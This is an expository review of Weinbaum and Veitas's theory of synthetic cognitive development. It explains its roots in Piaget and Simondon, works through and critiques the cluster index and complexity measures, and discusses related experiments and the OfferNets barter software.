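# Synthetic Cognitive Development: Weinbaum and Veitas's Model of How Intelligence Arises

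## What the paper argues and the theories it builds on

Synthetic cognitive development is a theory of how intelligence arises. David Weinbaum, who also publishes as Weaver, and Viktoras Veitas proposed it in 2014 at the Global Brain Institute, a research group at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. They argue that populations of agents can organise themselves into larger agents without a designer who fixes the result, and that intelligence lies in this process of organising. An agent is any unit that receives signals, has internal states and sends signals, such as a neuron, a person or a firm. Human childhood is the model case, and "synthetic" refers to the hope of one day producing the same kind of growth in other systems, including machines and societies.

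In *Synthetic Cognitive Development*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2014) start from the fact that the same person can learn to handle many kinds of problems, such as cooking, haggling and algebra. People aren't born with these abilities but acquire them through a long development, so Weinbaum and Veitas infer that an explanation of general intelligence should start with that development. In the abstract, they call cognitive development "a primary key to understanding the emergence of intelligent behavior".

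This inference needs support, because a thing's history isn't always the key to understanding it. An engineer can understand how a bridge carries its load without knowing the order in which the crew put up the girders. The plainest reason general intelligence might be different comes from the follow-up paper, *Open Ended Intelligence*, where Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) argue that general intelligence starts with forming problems, before solving them. If so, there is no fixed list of tasks by which to describe the finished product, and only the process is left to describe.

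This is a claim about understanding, and it is weaker than it may sound. If someone built a very capable machine with no thought for development, Weinbaum and Veitas could still reply that the builder doesn't understand why the machine's abilities generalise. This makes the claim hard to refute by building machines.

Weinbaum and Veitas, who contributed equally, posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in November 2014. The *European Physical Journal Special Topics* received it in March 2016 and published the revised version, *Synthetic cognitive development* (2016), online that June. It appears on pages 243 to 268 of volume 226, which is dated 2017. The abstract hardly changed between the two versions. Both end with the same topics for further research, towards "a computationally realizable model" in the preprint and "an implementable architecture" in the journal, so a computer implementation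 was still future work in 2016. Veitas (2019) took up that work in a doctoral thesis, *Synthetic Cognitive Development of decentralized self-organizing systems*, with Weinbaum on the advisory and examining committees.

The paper offers a descriptive model. It describes a population before and after a larger agent forms, and provides a measure, the cluster index, for identifying that agent. A generative model would also supply the rules by which the population changes from the first state to the second. Weinbaum and Veitas reserve that term for an architecture that someone could implement and watch develop. They outline two mechanisms such a model would need and leave the details to later work.

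### The psychology of development

Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist, held that children's thinking passes through stages in an invariant order. Weinbaum and Veitas take their example from the earliest of his eras, the sensorimotor period, which runs from birth to about two years. Columbia University's *Piaget's Eras and Stages of Physical-Cognative Development* lists its six stages:

1. The infant acts by reflex.
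2. The infant coordinates reflexes and repeats movements.
3. The infant acts so as to make interesting events happen again.
4. The infant uses means to reach ends, and searches for absent objects.
5. The infant experiments to find new means.
6. The infant uses mental imagery to invent new means and to recall absent objects and events.

Each stage builds on what the earlier ones produced. A baby must be able to repeat a movement before repeating it for its effect, and must act for effects before choosing among ways to produce them. The stages also show how objects come to exist for the child. At the first stage, an observer would not say that anything is an object from the baby's point of view, but by the sixth the child can think about a toy in another room.

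Robert Kegan, an American developmental psychologist, read this sequence as a series of changes in the boundary between the self and everything else. A small child can't separate itself from its impulses. An older child can notice an impulse and sometimes hold it back, because what was part of the self has become an object to it. In a passage reproduced in BYU-Idaho's *Meaning-Making Models of Development*, Kegan describes each stage as the consequence of a "subject-object balance or evolutionary truce". He describes movement between stages as differentiation followed by reintegration, in which the person emerges from something they had been embedded in and then relates to it. The boundary keeps changing through adolescence and adulthood, according to the Institute of Coaching's *The Evolving Self*, a short description of Kegan's 1982 book.

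In Kegan's account there is always some boundary, though it moves. The enactive approach to cognition, which Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced in *The Embodied Mind* in the early 1990s, is an account of how a boundary arises in the first place. In this account, cognition arises in the interaction between a living thing and its surroundings, neither of which is given in advance. The central activity is sense-making, through which a system comes to distinguish objects, relations and itself from what surrounds it. Weinbaum and Veitas describe even the line between the mental and the physical as a product of sense-making.

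Weinbaum and Veitas reach the same conclusion through an old dispute in philosophy. David Hume held that all knowledge derives from sense experience, which seems to require somebody who has the experience. Immanuel Kant therefore placed a subject, equipped with categories such as space and time, before any experience, but this left the origin of the subject and its categories unexplained. A theory of general intelligence that begins with an agent, its capacities and its goals has the same problem, because it assumes much of what it is meant to explain. Weinbaum and Veitas follow the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who proposed starting from a field that contains neither subjects nor objects and asking how both arise from it.

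### The scheme: dissonance, choice and coherence

Weinbaum and Veitas combine these ideas into a single scheme driven by cognitive dissonance, a term from social psychology for the tension between things a person believes, wants or does that don't fit together. In their scheme, a system begins in a fairly coherent state, in which its present ways of making sense can handle what it meets. When it meets things they can't handle, dissonance rises. High dissonance loosens the old organisation and opens up several ways of reorganising, and which one the system will take isn't determined in advance. Once it takes one, dissonance falls and coherence returns. The new organisation is more complex than the old because it has to accommodate whatever caused the dissonance, and it lasts until the system again meets things it can't handle.

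Much of this is Piaget's own account of change. In BYU-Idaho's summary, children are content with their way of thinking, become aware of its shortcomings, and then adopt a more sophisticated way of thinking without those shortcomings. Weinbaum and Veitas add that the crisis can have more than one outcome, whereas Piaget's child moves on to a single next stage.

Evidence for the psychological theory of dissonance has been mixed since Weinbaum and Veitas wrote. In the classic experiment, people write an essay against their own opinion, and those who believe they chose to do it are supposed to shift their opinion more than those told to do it. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024) tested this across many laboratories. Students who could choose whether to write in favour of higher tuition fees were no more likely to change their attitude than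 students who were told to, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*. One of the researchers said that another result in the study did tend to support the theory's core hypothesis. The replication casts doubt on a particular laboratory method, but it does little to weaken Weinbaum and Veitas's scheme, which needs only the much looser idea that unresolved conflict drives reorganisation. *Living Cognitive Society* (2016) even presents the same picture of development without the term, using levels of internal coordination instead of dissonance. But with so loose an idea, no one has said how to measure dissonance in, say, a company or a network of programs, so the scheme doesn't yet predict when a crisis will come.

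Weinbaum and Veitas generalise from child development, but their picture of calm periods broken by crises may also describe it poorly if children's growth is mostly gradual. According to *Intelligence and Cognitive Development*, most of Piaget's successors, the neo-Piagetians, gave up stages based on logical structures. They explain progress by a slow rise in a general limit on mental processing, together with better strategies and more knowledge.

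### Must the stages come in a fixed order?

The stages of human development follow a set order, and in Piaget's account they end with an adult form of reasoning. Weinbaum and Veitas claim that development in general requires neither a fixed order nor an endpoint. If each crisis leaves several paths open, another kind of system might go through different stages, or the same stages in a different order. The scheme also specifies no final stage.

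Weinbaum and Veitas support this with a conceptual argument and offer no experiment. They rely on the philosophy of individuation, in which the conditions of knowledge are not given beforehand, and conclude that one can conceive of cognitive development "without any inherent limits", but they don't show that it occurs.

For children, the evidence favours a fixed order of stages. *Stages in Theory and Experiment. Fuzzy-Structuralism and Piagetian Stages* quotes a summary of the research that the psychologist Pierre Dasen wrote in 1972 and still largely stood by in 1981. According to Dasen, a great majority of studies supported the sequence, though the pace and the ages varied considerably. This doesn't refute Weinbaum and Veitas, who are talking about development in general and not only about children, but it does raise the question of what keeps the order so steady.

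According to *Development and necessary norms of reasoning*, Piaget held that mental structures come from acting on the physical world, so their sequence reflects physical and biological facts. Researchers have observed the same early sequence in primates and some other mammals. If bodies and surroundings fix the order, a system without that kind of body, such as a market full of traders, could well develop along another route, as Weinbaum and Veitas want. But a robot that has to find its way among solid objects might repeat the infant's sequence quite closely, however many paths their scheme allows in principle.

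### Individuation

Weinbaum and Veitas generalise beyond human beings by drawing on Gilbert Simondon (1924–1989), a French philosopher whose 1958 doctoral thesis dealt with how individuals come into being. "Individual" here means any distinct thing, from a crystal to a person. Simondon complained that Western philosophy since Aristotle had started from finished individuals with stable properties and treated their origin as an afterthought. Weinbaum and Veitas use the Earth as an example. Astrophysicists explain its origin by citing a star, certain other conditions and a theory of how planets form. This explanation makes sense, but it derives one individual from others that already exist, using a principle that is already complete. Applied to a mind, this kind of explanation always needs some earlier mind-like thing to start from.

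Simondon reversed the usual order by putting individuation, the process by which an individual comes into being, before the individual. He saw the individual as a passing phase of that process. The preindividual, a condition of tensions not yet resolved into definite things, precedes the individual. Some of it remains in the individual, which is why the individual can change again.

The contrast with Aristotle may be too sharp. *About time*, an essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, objects that Aristotle's individuals were never static, since Socrates is born and can later change, for instance by dyeing his hair. The objection seems historically right, but it matters less for Weinbaum and Veitas because they are interested in deeper changes. When an infant begins to search for hidden objects, the range of things that can exist for the infant has changed.

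Weinbaum and Veitas also give a more everyday example of individuation, an argument between two people. The two hold different views of a situation in which they must act together, and their desire to persuade each other supplies the energy. As they talk they settle some points, which give the pair a structure that an outsider could describe ("they agree about the money"). This structure is the individuated part of the system. The points still in dispute are the preindividual part, which may lead to further agreement or undo the agreement they already have. If their differences turn out to be deeper than either of them thought, the argument may grow heated or break down into violence. In the extreme case, which Simondon called disparity, the two share no language and have to work out what counts as a signal before they can disagree about anything.

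While the argument lasts, the pair is metastable, meaning that its stability is temporary and can give way to a new arrangement. Physicists often picture metastability as a ball in a landscape of hills and valleys, where height stands for energy. The ball rolls back into its valley after a small push, but a strong enough push sends it over a ridge into the next one. That landscape is fixed, whereas in Simondon's metastability the valleys shift as the ball moves, because the relations between the variables are still forming. The valleys stabilize only as those relations do.

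Transduction is Simondon's name for the mechanism by which all this happens. Activity shapes structure, and structure in turn shapes the next activity. His image for it is a crystal growing from a tiny seed in a saturated solution, where each layer of molecules, once in place, serves as the base on which the next one forms. The process is a chain in which structures and operations alternate. In symbols, each step has the form

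$$S_{n+1} = O_n(S_n)$$

where $S_n$ is the structure at step $n$ and $O_n$ is the operation that turns it into the next one. A structure limits which operations can follow it, and an operation can turn a given structure into only a limited number of new ones. Early on, the series may be close to random. Later some structures and operations start to recur and to hold each other within bounds, and at that point an individual has appeared, though it may still fall apart. The authors compare the chain to a program that can rewrite its own code. The code changes the data, and since the code is itself data, it changes too.

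Veitas uses a similar image, crystals collecting on a cotton thread in a jar of salt water. Nobody can know their exact shape beforehand, and growth stops only when someone pulls the thread out. The image works well for growth that builds on itself, but less well for novelty. The theory requires patterns that nothing has settled in advance, and table salt always crystallises in the same cubic lattice.

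### Why ordinary self-organisation is not enough

Self-organisation is the emergence of order without anyone directing it. Dynamical systems theory usually describes it as a system moving through a space of possible states and settling near one of a few of them, called attractors. Weinbaum and Veitas accept that individuation looks much like this, since in both cases structure appears as tensions relax. But they object that this description fixes the space of states in advance. Whoever defines that space has already decided what the variables are and how they can combine, and so has done the sense-making for the system. Such a system can select among possibilities but can't acquire new kinds of possibility. Individuation requires that the space itself can change, including the number of variables and the relations between them.

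A mathematician might answer that this only calls for a bigger space. Once the description includes whatever makes the landscape shift, the whole process becomes movement in a larger space that stays fixed. The self-rewriting program is open to this objection, since on a computer with finite memory it never leaves the finite set of states the memory can hold. Weinbaum and Veitas could respond that the larger description is useless in practice. On their account, the outcome of an encounter between incompatible agents depends on that particular encounter, so no one can deduce it from principles or predict it from past cases. That response is reasonable, but it supports only the weaker claim that a fixed space is a poor tool for describing development, not the claim that development must go beyond any such space.

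The stronger claim is hard to uphold, as the formal part of Weinbaum and Veitas's paper shows. Their model starts with a population of *N* agents, each with inputs, outputs and internal states, which is the sort of ready-made space they object to. Their measure comes from Claude Shannon's information theory, although they had just explained that this theory assumes a code that sender and receiver already agree on, and that Simondon refused to reduce information to signals. They acknowledge at least part of this problem. They call it "a necessary descriptive scaffolding" to describe distinct agents and states before explaining how such distinctions arise.

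## How the model tells where an agent ends and its environment begins

In Weinbaum and Veitas's model, the *N* agents form a population, *P*, and exchange signals through a network. The agents behave in many different ways, but several of them can produce any given kind of behaviour. At first *P* has no internal divisions. Later some agents coordinate closely enough to form a group, *U*, and the rest become that group's environment, *E*. Some members of *U* sense changes in *E* and others act on it. The group as a whole is a new agent, called the super-agent.

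The same description applies at every scale. The super-agents that form at one scale are the ordinary agents of the next, much as cells make up people and people make up firms. Agents at a lower scale usually have to be more stable than those above them, because a group is unlikely to hold together while its parts keep falling apart. Interactions are also slower at higher scales. Neurons exchange signals in milliseconds, whereas two firms may take weeks to agree on a contract.

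Weinbaum and Veitas use the cluster index to determine which agents belong to *U*. Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman devised the index in the 1990s to find groups of brain regions that work together.

### Entropy, integration and the cluster index

Entropy, written *H*, measures how uncertain an agent's state is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, two fair coins have 2 bits, and an agent that never changes has none. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one agent's state reduces the uncertainty about another's:

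$$MI(a,b) = H(a) + H(b) - H(a,b)$$

Here $H(a,b)$ is the entropy of the two agents taken together. If the agents are independent, their mutual information is zero.

Integration extends the idea to a group *X* of any size. It is the sum of the members' separate entropies minus their joint entropy:

$$I(X) = \sum_{i \in X} H(p_i) - H(X)$$

The cluster index divides this by the mutual information between the group and everything outside it:

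$$CI(X) = \frac{I(X)}{MI(X,\,P-X)}$$

An index of 1 or less means the group doesn't stand out from its surroundings, and an index well above 1 indicates a distinct cluster. The primary functional cluster is the largest group with the highest index, provided no smaller group inside it scores higher. It has to leave out at least one agent, or it would have no environment. Weinbaum and Veitas identify this cluster with *U*. They can find further clusters by repeating the search, so one population may contain several super-agents.

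For example, four fair coin tosses, *x*, *y*, *z* and *u*, could determine the states of four agents, with each state consisting of two of the results: A = (*x*, *y*), B = (*x*, *y*), C = (*y*, *z*) and D = (*z*, *u*). Each agent then has an entropy of 2 bits, and the population has 4 bits.

| Group | Integration (bits) | Mutual information with the rest (bits) | Cluster index |
|---|---|---|---|
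| {A, B} | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| {B, C} | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |
| {C, D} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {A, B, C} | 3 | 1 | 3 |

A and B are identical, so they share both of their bits, and their only link to anything outside the pair is *y*, which C also has. {B, C} scores low because A, which is identical to B, is outside the group. No group missing from the table scores above 1. The primary functional cluster is therefore {A, B, C}, and D is its environment.

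### The effect of group size

This result is less secure than it looks. {A, B} and {A, B, C} each share 1 bit with the outside, so the larger group ranks higher only because its integration is higher, and adding a member to a group never lowers its integration. The pair is more integrated for its size, with 2 bits out of a possible 2, while the trio has 3 out of a possible 4. Weinbaum and Veitas admit in a footnote that their simplified formulas ignore group size.

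Tononi's group had already proposed a correction, according to *Asymptotic Information-Theoretic Detection of Dynamical Organization in Complex Systems* (D'Addese, Sani and colleagues, 2021). The correction compares each cluster with groups of the same size in a "homogeneous system", which has the same number of variables but no organisation. *The search for candidate relevant subsets of variables in complex systems* (Villani, Roli and colleagues, 2015) used this comparison to calculate how many standard deviations a group's index lies above the average for its size.

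D’Addese and colleagues went further and dropped the denominator. They score a group by its integration alone, using

$$z = \frac{2n \ln(2)\, I - d}{\sqrt{2d}}$$

where *n* is the number of observations, *I* is in bits, and *d* depends on how many states the group could take. The correction is necessary because integration estimated from limited data comes out above zero even when the agents are independent, and the error grows with *d*. In the coin example *d* is 9 for the pair and 54 for the trio. With 80 observations in exactly the expected proportions, {A, B} scores about 50 and {A, B, C} about 27. So the boundary that the simple index draws around three agents moves to two. The method then treats the pair as a single unit and searches again for anything that should join it.

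The index is also undefined for a group that shares nothing with its environment. Suppose D's state consisted of two coins that no other agent has. {A, B, C} would then share nothing with D, and its index would be 3 divided by 0. Villani and colleagues analyse such groups separately, which is fine for exploring data but more awkward in a definition of an agent, because the group with the clearest possible boundary has no score. Weinbaum and Veitas could answer that a group that exchanges nothing with its surroundings isn't an agent in their sense. But a group that exchanges very little can still have a very large index, even if its members are only loosely connected.

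### Tests on systems with known groups

Villani and colleagues tested the corrected index on simulated systems whose organisation they knew. In one of these, a leader takes the value 0 or 1 at random and its followers copy it, with some noise, while outsiders sometimes copy a random member of the group. The index still ranked the true group first when each follower ignored the leader and chose at random 80% of the time, as long as outsiders rarely copied the group. In one such case, a standard method that clusters variables by pairwise correlation missed the group. In a simulated chemical reactor with 26 molecular species, the two highest-scoring groups matched the two separate reaction pathways.

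The index did worse in a later test by D'Addese and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers. They also simulated a reactor with 26 species and two pathways, a chain and a ring of reactions, but the corrected index didn't correctly identify the pathways. Repeated searches that scored by integration alone recovered both. The earlier team disturbed its reactor by removing molecules that the reactions had built, while the later team cut the supply of raw ingredients. This may explain some of the difference in results.

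D'Addese and colleagues attribute the problem to the index's denominator, the mutual information between a group and its environment. This can be low because the group interacts weakly with everything outside it, or because it interacts strongly with one small part of the outside and not at all with the rest. In the second case the boundary is probably in the wrong place, but the index doesn't distinguish the two cases. Their fix has a drawback for Weinbaum and Veitas, because the denominator is the only part of the formula that refers to the environment. Without it, the method identifies agents by how strongly their parts are integrated and doesn't directly measure how separate they are from their environment.

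Checking every group to find the best one is also impractical, because a population of *N* agents has about $2^N$ groups, or roughly $10^{30}$ for 100 agents. Villani and colleagues sampled groups at random and also tried adding one member at a time to the best group of each size. The second method works because good groups usually contain smaller good groups. But they point out that, for the same reason, the question of which of several nested groups is the relevant one may be ill-defined.

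Even a fast search needs enough data. For 21 unrelated two-state variables, D'Addese and colleagues found that 50 observations gave reliable estimates of integration for groups of up to 7, and 10,000 observations for groups of up to 14. Doubling the group size therefore took 200 times as much data. Estimating integration in a firm with dozens of employees, each with many more than two states, looks infeasible unless someone first drastically simplifies the description.

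### The dynamic core

A super-agent's members can change. Weinbaum and Veitas repeat the calculation at intervals and obtain a series of primary functional clusters. They call the entity that this series traces through time the dynamic core, a term they take from Edelman and Tononi. Edelman and Tononi developed the idea for the brain and connected consciousness with synchronised activity among groups of neurons. Weinbaum and Veitas extend the idea to any population of agents.

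Because the boundary gradually shifts, a stimulus can arrive through one set of members and the response can leave through others that joined later. In the follow-up paper, Weinbaum and Veitas say such entities have a fluid identity. Successive versions share most of their members, but after many changes the entity may differ radically from the original.

The calculation has to cover a period long enough to estimate the entropies but short enough that the membership hasn't changed much. Weinbaum and Veitas assume such a period exists because they take the core to change slowly compared with the signals its members exchange. Their definition also has no condition linking each cluster in the series to the next. If the leading group's index slipped from 3 to 2.9 while an unrelated group reached 3, the unrelated group would become the core. It would be odd to call the two groups the same agent,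 so the definition needs a further rule about continuity.

### Complexity and the measure of intelligence

Once they have found a cluster, Weinbaum and Veitas ask how varied its behaviour can be. They use another of Tononi and Edelman's measures, internal complexity. For a cluster *X* with *M* members it is

$$C_{int}(X) = \sum_{k=1}^{M/2} \langle MI(X^k,\, X - X^k) \rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the average over all subgroups of size *k*, so the formula measures how much the parts of the cluster depend on one another across all the ways of dividing it. For {A, B, C}, the sum has only the term for single agents. A shares 2 bits with the other two, B shares 2 and C shares 1, which gives an average of 5/3 bits. Weinbaum and Veitas suggest that a high value may indicate a large capacity for memory.

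Input complexity is the mutual information between the cluster's sensors and the environment while the rest of the cluster stays fixed. Output complexity is the same quantity for the members that act on the environment. Weinbaum and Veitas define interactive complexity as the mutual information between the cluster and its environment with nothing held fixed. This is also the denominator of the cluster index, so of two equally integrated clusters, the one that shares more information with its environment counts as less of an agent. That seems backwards for a theory in which cognition consists of interaction with the environment.

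The account of complexity has a more basic inconsistency. Weinbaum and Veitas write that fully independent agents could be said to have the highest complexity, because their joint entropy is as large as possible, though such a collection wouldn't count as a cluster. They repeat the claim about independent agents in the 2015 paper. But independent agents have no mutual information, so their complexity is zero by the formula.

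Weinbaum and Veitas also expect a very tightly integrated group to have low complexity, since it has few joint states. The formula doesn't always give this result either. If C becomes a third copy of (*x*, *y*), the trio's possible joint states fall from eight to four, yet its complexity rises from 5/3 to 2 bits. The formula fits their expectation better in larger groups. Four identical two-bit agents have a complexity of 4 bits, whereas four two-bit agents arranged so that any two determine the other two have a complexity of 6. The easiest fix is probably to keep the formula and drop the claim about independent agents.

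The inconsistency matters because Weinbaum and Veitas build on it in 2015, when they propose a measure of the intelligence at work in a population at time *t*:

$$Int_t(P) = \mathcal{F}\big(I_t(P),\, OC_t(P)\big)$$

$OC$, operational complexity, is the complexity formula applied to the whole population. Weinbaum and Veitas argue that intelligence needs a balance of integration and operational complexity, because high integration alone could mean that the agents merely move in lockstep, and high complexity alone could mean that they are unrelated. The second reason fails for the formula they give, by which unrelated agents score zero on both measures. Weinbaum and Veitas also never specify the function $\mathcal{F}$, so there is no way to turn the example's values for four agents, 4 bits of integration and about 4.1 bits of operational complexity, into a figure for intelligence.

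### Copying, causation and meaning

Agents can be integrated because they copy one another or because they complement one another. Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that the word "integration" conflates the two. Suppose that two agents both show *x* and a third shows *y*. Their integration is 1 bit, all of it from copying. Now suppose instead that one agent shows *x*, another shows *y*, and the third shows whether *x* and *y* differ. No agent alone carries any information about another, but any two determine the third. The integration is again 1 bit. Internal complexity does differ between these cases, at 2/3 of a bit in the first and 1 bit in the second, but it doesn't measure copying and complementing separately. Information decomposition does, but Riedl and Rosas call the full calculation intractable for six or more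 variables.

An experiment with language models suggests that the difference matters in practice. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), Riedl had groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents play a guessing game. Each agent proposed a number without seeing the others' proposals, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. After every round, the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three sets of instructions: plain ones, ones that gave each agent a persona, and ones that gave each agent a persona and asked it to think about what the other agents might do.

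The states of three agents, taken together, clearly helped to predict the group's next error only with the added request. Riedl says these groups turned from collections of individuals into collectives, but they didn't succeed significantly more often than the others. Groups did better when they had both overlapping information and synergy, which is information available only from several agents jointly. Neither predicted success by itself. The main results come from a single task, and because Riedl chose the members of each group in advance, the experiment doesn't test whether a measure can find a boundary. The results do suggest that a tightly integrated group isn't necessarily more capable.

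None of the measures in the 2014 paper show which agents influence which. The four agents in the coin example never send each other anything and only read from the same coins, yet {A, B, C} still gets an index of 3. Villani and colleagues acknowledge that their index reflects frequencies, not causes. Shuffling the order of the observations leaves the index unchanged, which is odd for a theory about development.

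Other researchers have built time into the definition of an individual. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, define individuals as aggregates that carry information from their past into their future. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, adds experiments on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update by a fixed rule. These experiments change a region of the grid at one time to find out which regions change later as a result.

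Doubrovinski's criterion handles a case that the cluster index gets wrong, or at least leaves open. A and B are exact copies, so the index groups them together. Doubrovinski's criterion treats them as separate if changes to one never reach the other. Doubrovinski also requires an individual's content to change by only a few bits per step, although it may change completely over many steps. The dynamic core has no condition of this kind.

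Doubrovinski proves that two systems can have identical observed histories and still contain different individuals. Under this definition of an individual, no formula that uses only observed states, including the cluster index, can always find the right boundary. Weinbaum and Veitas could adopt the definition fairly easily, since their input and output complexity already require someone to hold part of a cluster fixed. The definition would be much harder to apply to a firm or a society, where few such experiments are possible.

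Even a causal measure would leave out what the signals mean. For example, two traders who always do the opposite of each other share as much mutual information as two who always do the same, though the first pair's trades cancel out and the second pair's add up. In the 2015 paper, Weinbaum and Veitas acknowledge that statistics of the signals may be enough for neurons and similarly simple agents, but that a measure for human decision makers must also include "what difference do they make for the agents". They leave that measure, which would show how well a population is coordinated, as an open problem.

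## How agents would combine into larger agents, and what has been built

The cluster index can identify a larger agent only once it exists. To explain how one would form, Weinbaum and Veitas propose a process made of four elementary operations: creating, strengthening, weakening and destroying links between agents.

The process starts with agents that behave in varied ways and exchange signals. Links between agents that turn out to be compatible grow stronger, and other links tend to weaken. Agents affect each other through these links, so the changed network alters which agents influence which others, and therefore which links strengthen next. This is transduction, with the network as the structure and the exchange of signals as the operation. It continues until the network settles into fairly stable groups, the super-agents.

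Weinbaum and Veitas describe the combining of agents as a kind of evolution, in which differences between agents provide the variation and compatibility is the basis for selection. Compatible groups persist "by definition", since the process strengthens compatible links. But this guarantees only that compatible agents stay linked. The theory also needs linked groups to act as units and do things their members couldn't, and stronger links don't guarantee either.

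They give no equation for the links. A simple rule that fits their description would be

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\,x_i x_j - \delta\,w_t$$

where $w$ is the strength of the link between agents *i* and *j*, $x$ is 1 when an agent is active and 0 when it isn't, and $\eta$ and $\delta$ set how fast links grow and fade. If the two agents are active together for a fraction *p* of the time, the link settles at around $\eta p/\delta$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, agents that are active together half the time end up with a link of about 1, and agents that are active together a tenth of the time end up with 0.2.

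This rule goes wrong with agents that are often active. Two unrelated agents, each active 90% of the time, will coincide 81% of the time by chance, which gives them a link of about 1.6. Two agents active only 20% of the time, but always together, get a link of 0.4. The rule therefore links the unrelated pair more strongly, even though their mutual information is zero and the cluster index would never group them together. A builder could fix this by subtracting the coincidences expected by chance. Still, the example shows that a plausible growth rule can group agents differently from the cluster index, and Weinbaum and Veitas don't show that their own rule would match it.

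### Three kinds of compatibility

The simplest kind of compatibility is synchronization. Agents that become active at the same time strengthen their links, since the timing suggests that the same event, or connected events, affected them. The standard example is the Hebbian rule in neuroscience, by which neurons that fire together strengthen their connections.

Coherence is compatibility of meaning, and the agents needn't act at the same time. Suppose one doctor reads an X-ray on Monday and another reads a blood test on Thursday, and both results point to pneumonia. Their findings support each other, so the link between the two doctors should strengthen. But someone or something has to determine that the two tests bear on the same question. Weinbaum and Veitas admit that the criterion is "underspecified" in its general form. They expect it to work only among fairly complex agents, whose signals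 already represent objects that formed at a lower scale and supply the context.

Agents are coordinated when their functions are compatible and they achieve something together. A living cell is the clearest case, because its membrane holds in the chemicals that rebuild the membrane. The function here is to maintain the group that performs it, so no outside observer has to define that function. In other cases, the standard for judging what the agents achieve comes from outside the group, for instance through a value system.

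Weinbaum and Veitas call synchronization and coherence special cases of coordination. That seems doubtful for synchronization, since huge numbers of neurons fire together during an epileptic seizure and the brain works worse. If the three can conflict, a builder needs to know which takes priority, and Weinbaum and Veitas don't say. They allow that further kinds of compatibility may appear as a system develops.

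### How a signal sustains itself

Weinbaum and Veitas illustrate mutual selection with two groups of agents, *A* and *B*, which have links both within and between them:

1. An agent in *A* sends a signal, and some agents in *B* respond with signals of their own.
2. The activity spreads inside *B* and also back to *A*, where some agents respond in turn.
3. After a few exchanges, a signal may reach the agent that started it all and cause it to send something similar to its first signal.
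4. The loop is now closed, and the activity keeps going until other signals disrupt it.

Which loop forms depends on the signals as well as the wiring. Other routes may lead back to the first agent, but activity follows them only if signals with the right content arrive at the right time. The agents on the successful route have in this sense selected each other. If synchronization also strengthens their links, the same loop should start more easily next time.

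The idea comes from Gerald Edelman's theory of neuronal group selection. In this theory, the brain contains many varied groups of neurons, and experience selects among them by strengthening or weakening their connections. Edelman called the back-and-forth signalling reentry. Weinbaum and Veitas extend the theory from neurons to agents of any kind and add coherence and coordination to synchronization.

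### Growing an agent, and the objection from fixed states

To grow an artificial general intelligence rather than engineer one, developers would supply the starting agents, the rules for changing links and some initial constraints, but not the final structure. Mammals, for example, start with eyes, ears and pain receptors and their neural wiring. This differs from ordinary machine learning only in degree, since developers who train a neural network don't choose its final connection strengths either, though they usually fix its layout and objective.

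The earlier objection that a program never leaves its fixed set of possible states applies to this plan. Weinbaum and Veitas reply that any concrete case needs some presuppositions to start from, but the general scheme isn't tied to any particular ones. This is true, but each actual system would still be confined to the possible states defined by its own initial presuppositions.

Their comparison of transduction to self-rewriting code is a better reply, because such code can change what the program is able to do next. *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (2018), a paper on open-ended evolution, quotes a similar requirement that mutations must be able to rewrite programs, not just change their parameters. Giving a thermostat a new target temperature doesn't make it a different kind of device, but letting it rewrite its instructions might.

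Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, tried this at Google. They filled 32 grids with 524,288 programs, each made of 32 random bytes of machine code, and assigned each grid a polynomial to calculate. When two programs interact, the computer joins their code, runs it as one program and splits the result in two, so either program can be overwritten. The system has no command for reproduction. Programs that calculate their grid's polynomial correctly interact more often.

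Programs that copied themselves arose from the random bytes and took over. The early ones needed nearly all their 32 bytes for copying, so the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. Later ones used a single instruction that copies a whole block of memory, which left room for code that calculates. When the researchers removed that instruction, a copying loop evolved in its place, but it took over reliably only if there were tasks to solve. The tasks therefore affected how the programs reproduced, and the space needed for copying limited which tasks they could solve, which is quite close to what Weinbaum and Veitas mean by structure and activity shaping each other.

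The objection still applies, because the population occupies a fixed 16 megabytes of memory. That allows $2^{134{,}217{,}728}$ states, a number with about 40 million digits, so nobody could have found the copying loop by listing them all. The biologist Stuart Kauffman's stronger argument, in *Beyond networks, towards adaptive systems* (2024), is that each step an adaptive system takes changes both the state space and the laws by which the system moves. That didn't happen here, where the instruction set and the 32-byte limit never changed. So the experiment supports only the weaker, practical claim that a grown system can develop an organisation its builder didn't foresee.

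In the same experiment, the population solved more of the harder tasks when the researchers replaced evolved copying with built-in, exact copying. This is a difficulty for anyone who hopes growth will produce more capable systems. The experiment also doesn't test whether larger agents form, because all the tasks were polynomials, which the programs had no means of solving cooperatively.

In the 2019 thesis, Veitas responds to the objection differently, by distinguishing closed from open computing. A closed computation gets all its input at the start and eventually returns an answer. An open one keeps interacting with its surroundings, and what it computes takes shape along the way. Veitas's model for this is the "unorganised machine" that Alan Turing described in 1948, in which many simple units have random connections until outside interference organises them for some purpose. If people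 and other machines can keep joining a system, its initial code no longer fixes what it can become. The openness comes from the surroundings, which fits the enactive view of cognition well, but a simulation that runs without outside contact can't demonstrate that openness.

### OfferNets

In Veitas's software, the agents are small programs that run independently and send each other messages. They also share a graph, a network of linked records that each agent can search and change. A link that one agent adds can guide later searches, much as an ant's scent trail guides other ants.

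The test case, OfferNets, is a barter market. If Ann offers a bicycle and wants a guitar, Ben offers a guitar and wants a lamp, and Cem offers a lamp and wants a bicycle, all three can trade without money. The software looks for such cycles of trades. Each item is represented by a number between 0 and 1, and the similarity of two items is 1 minus the difference between their numbers. One search links items that are similar enough, and another follows the links from an agent's offer to see whether they lead back to it. In an example with 75 agents and 306 items, the similarity search added 46,574 links.

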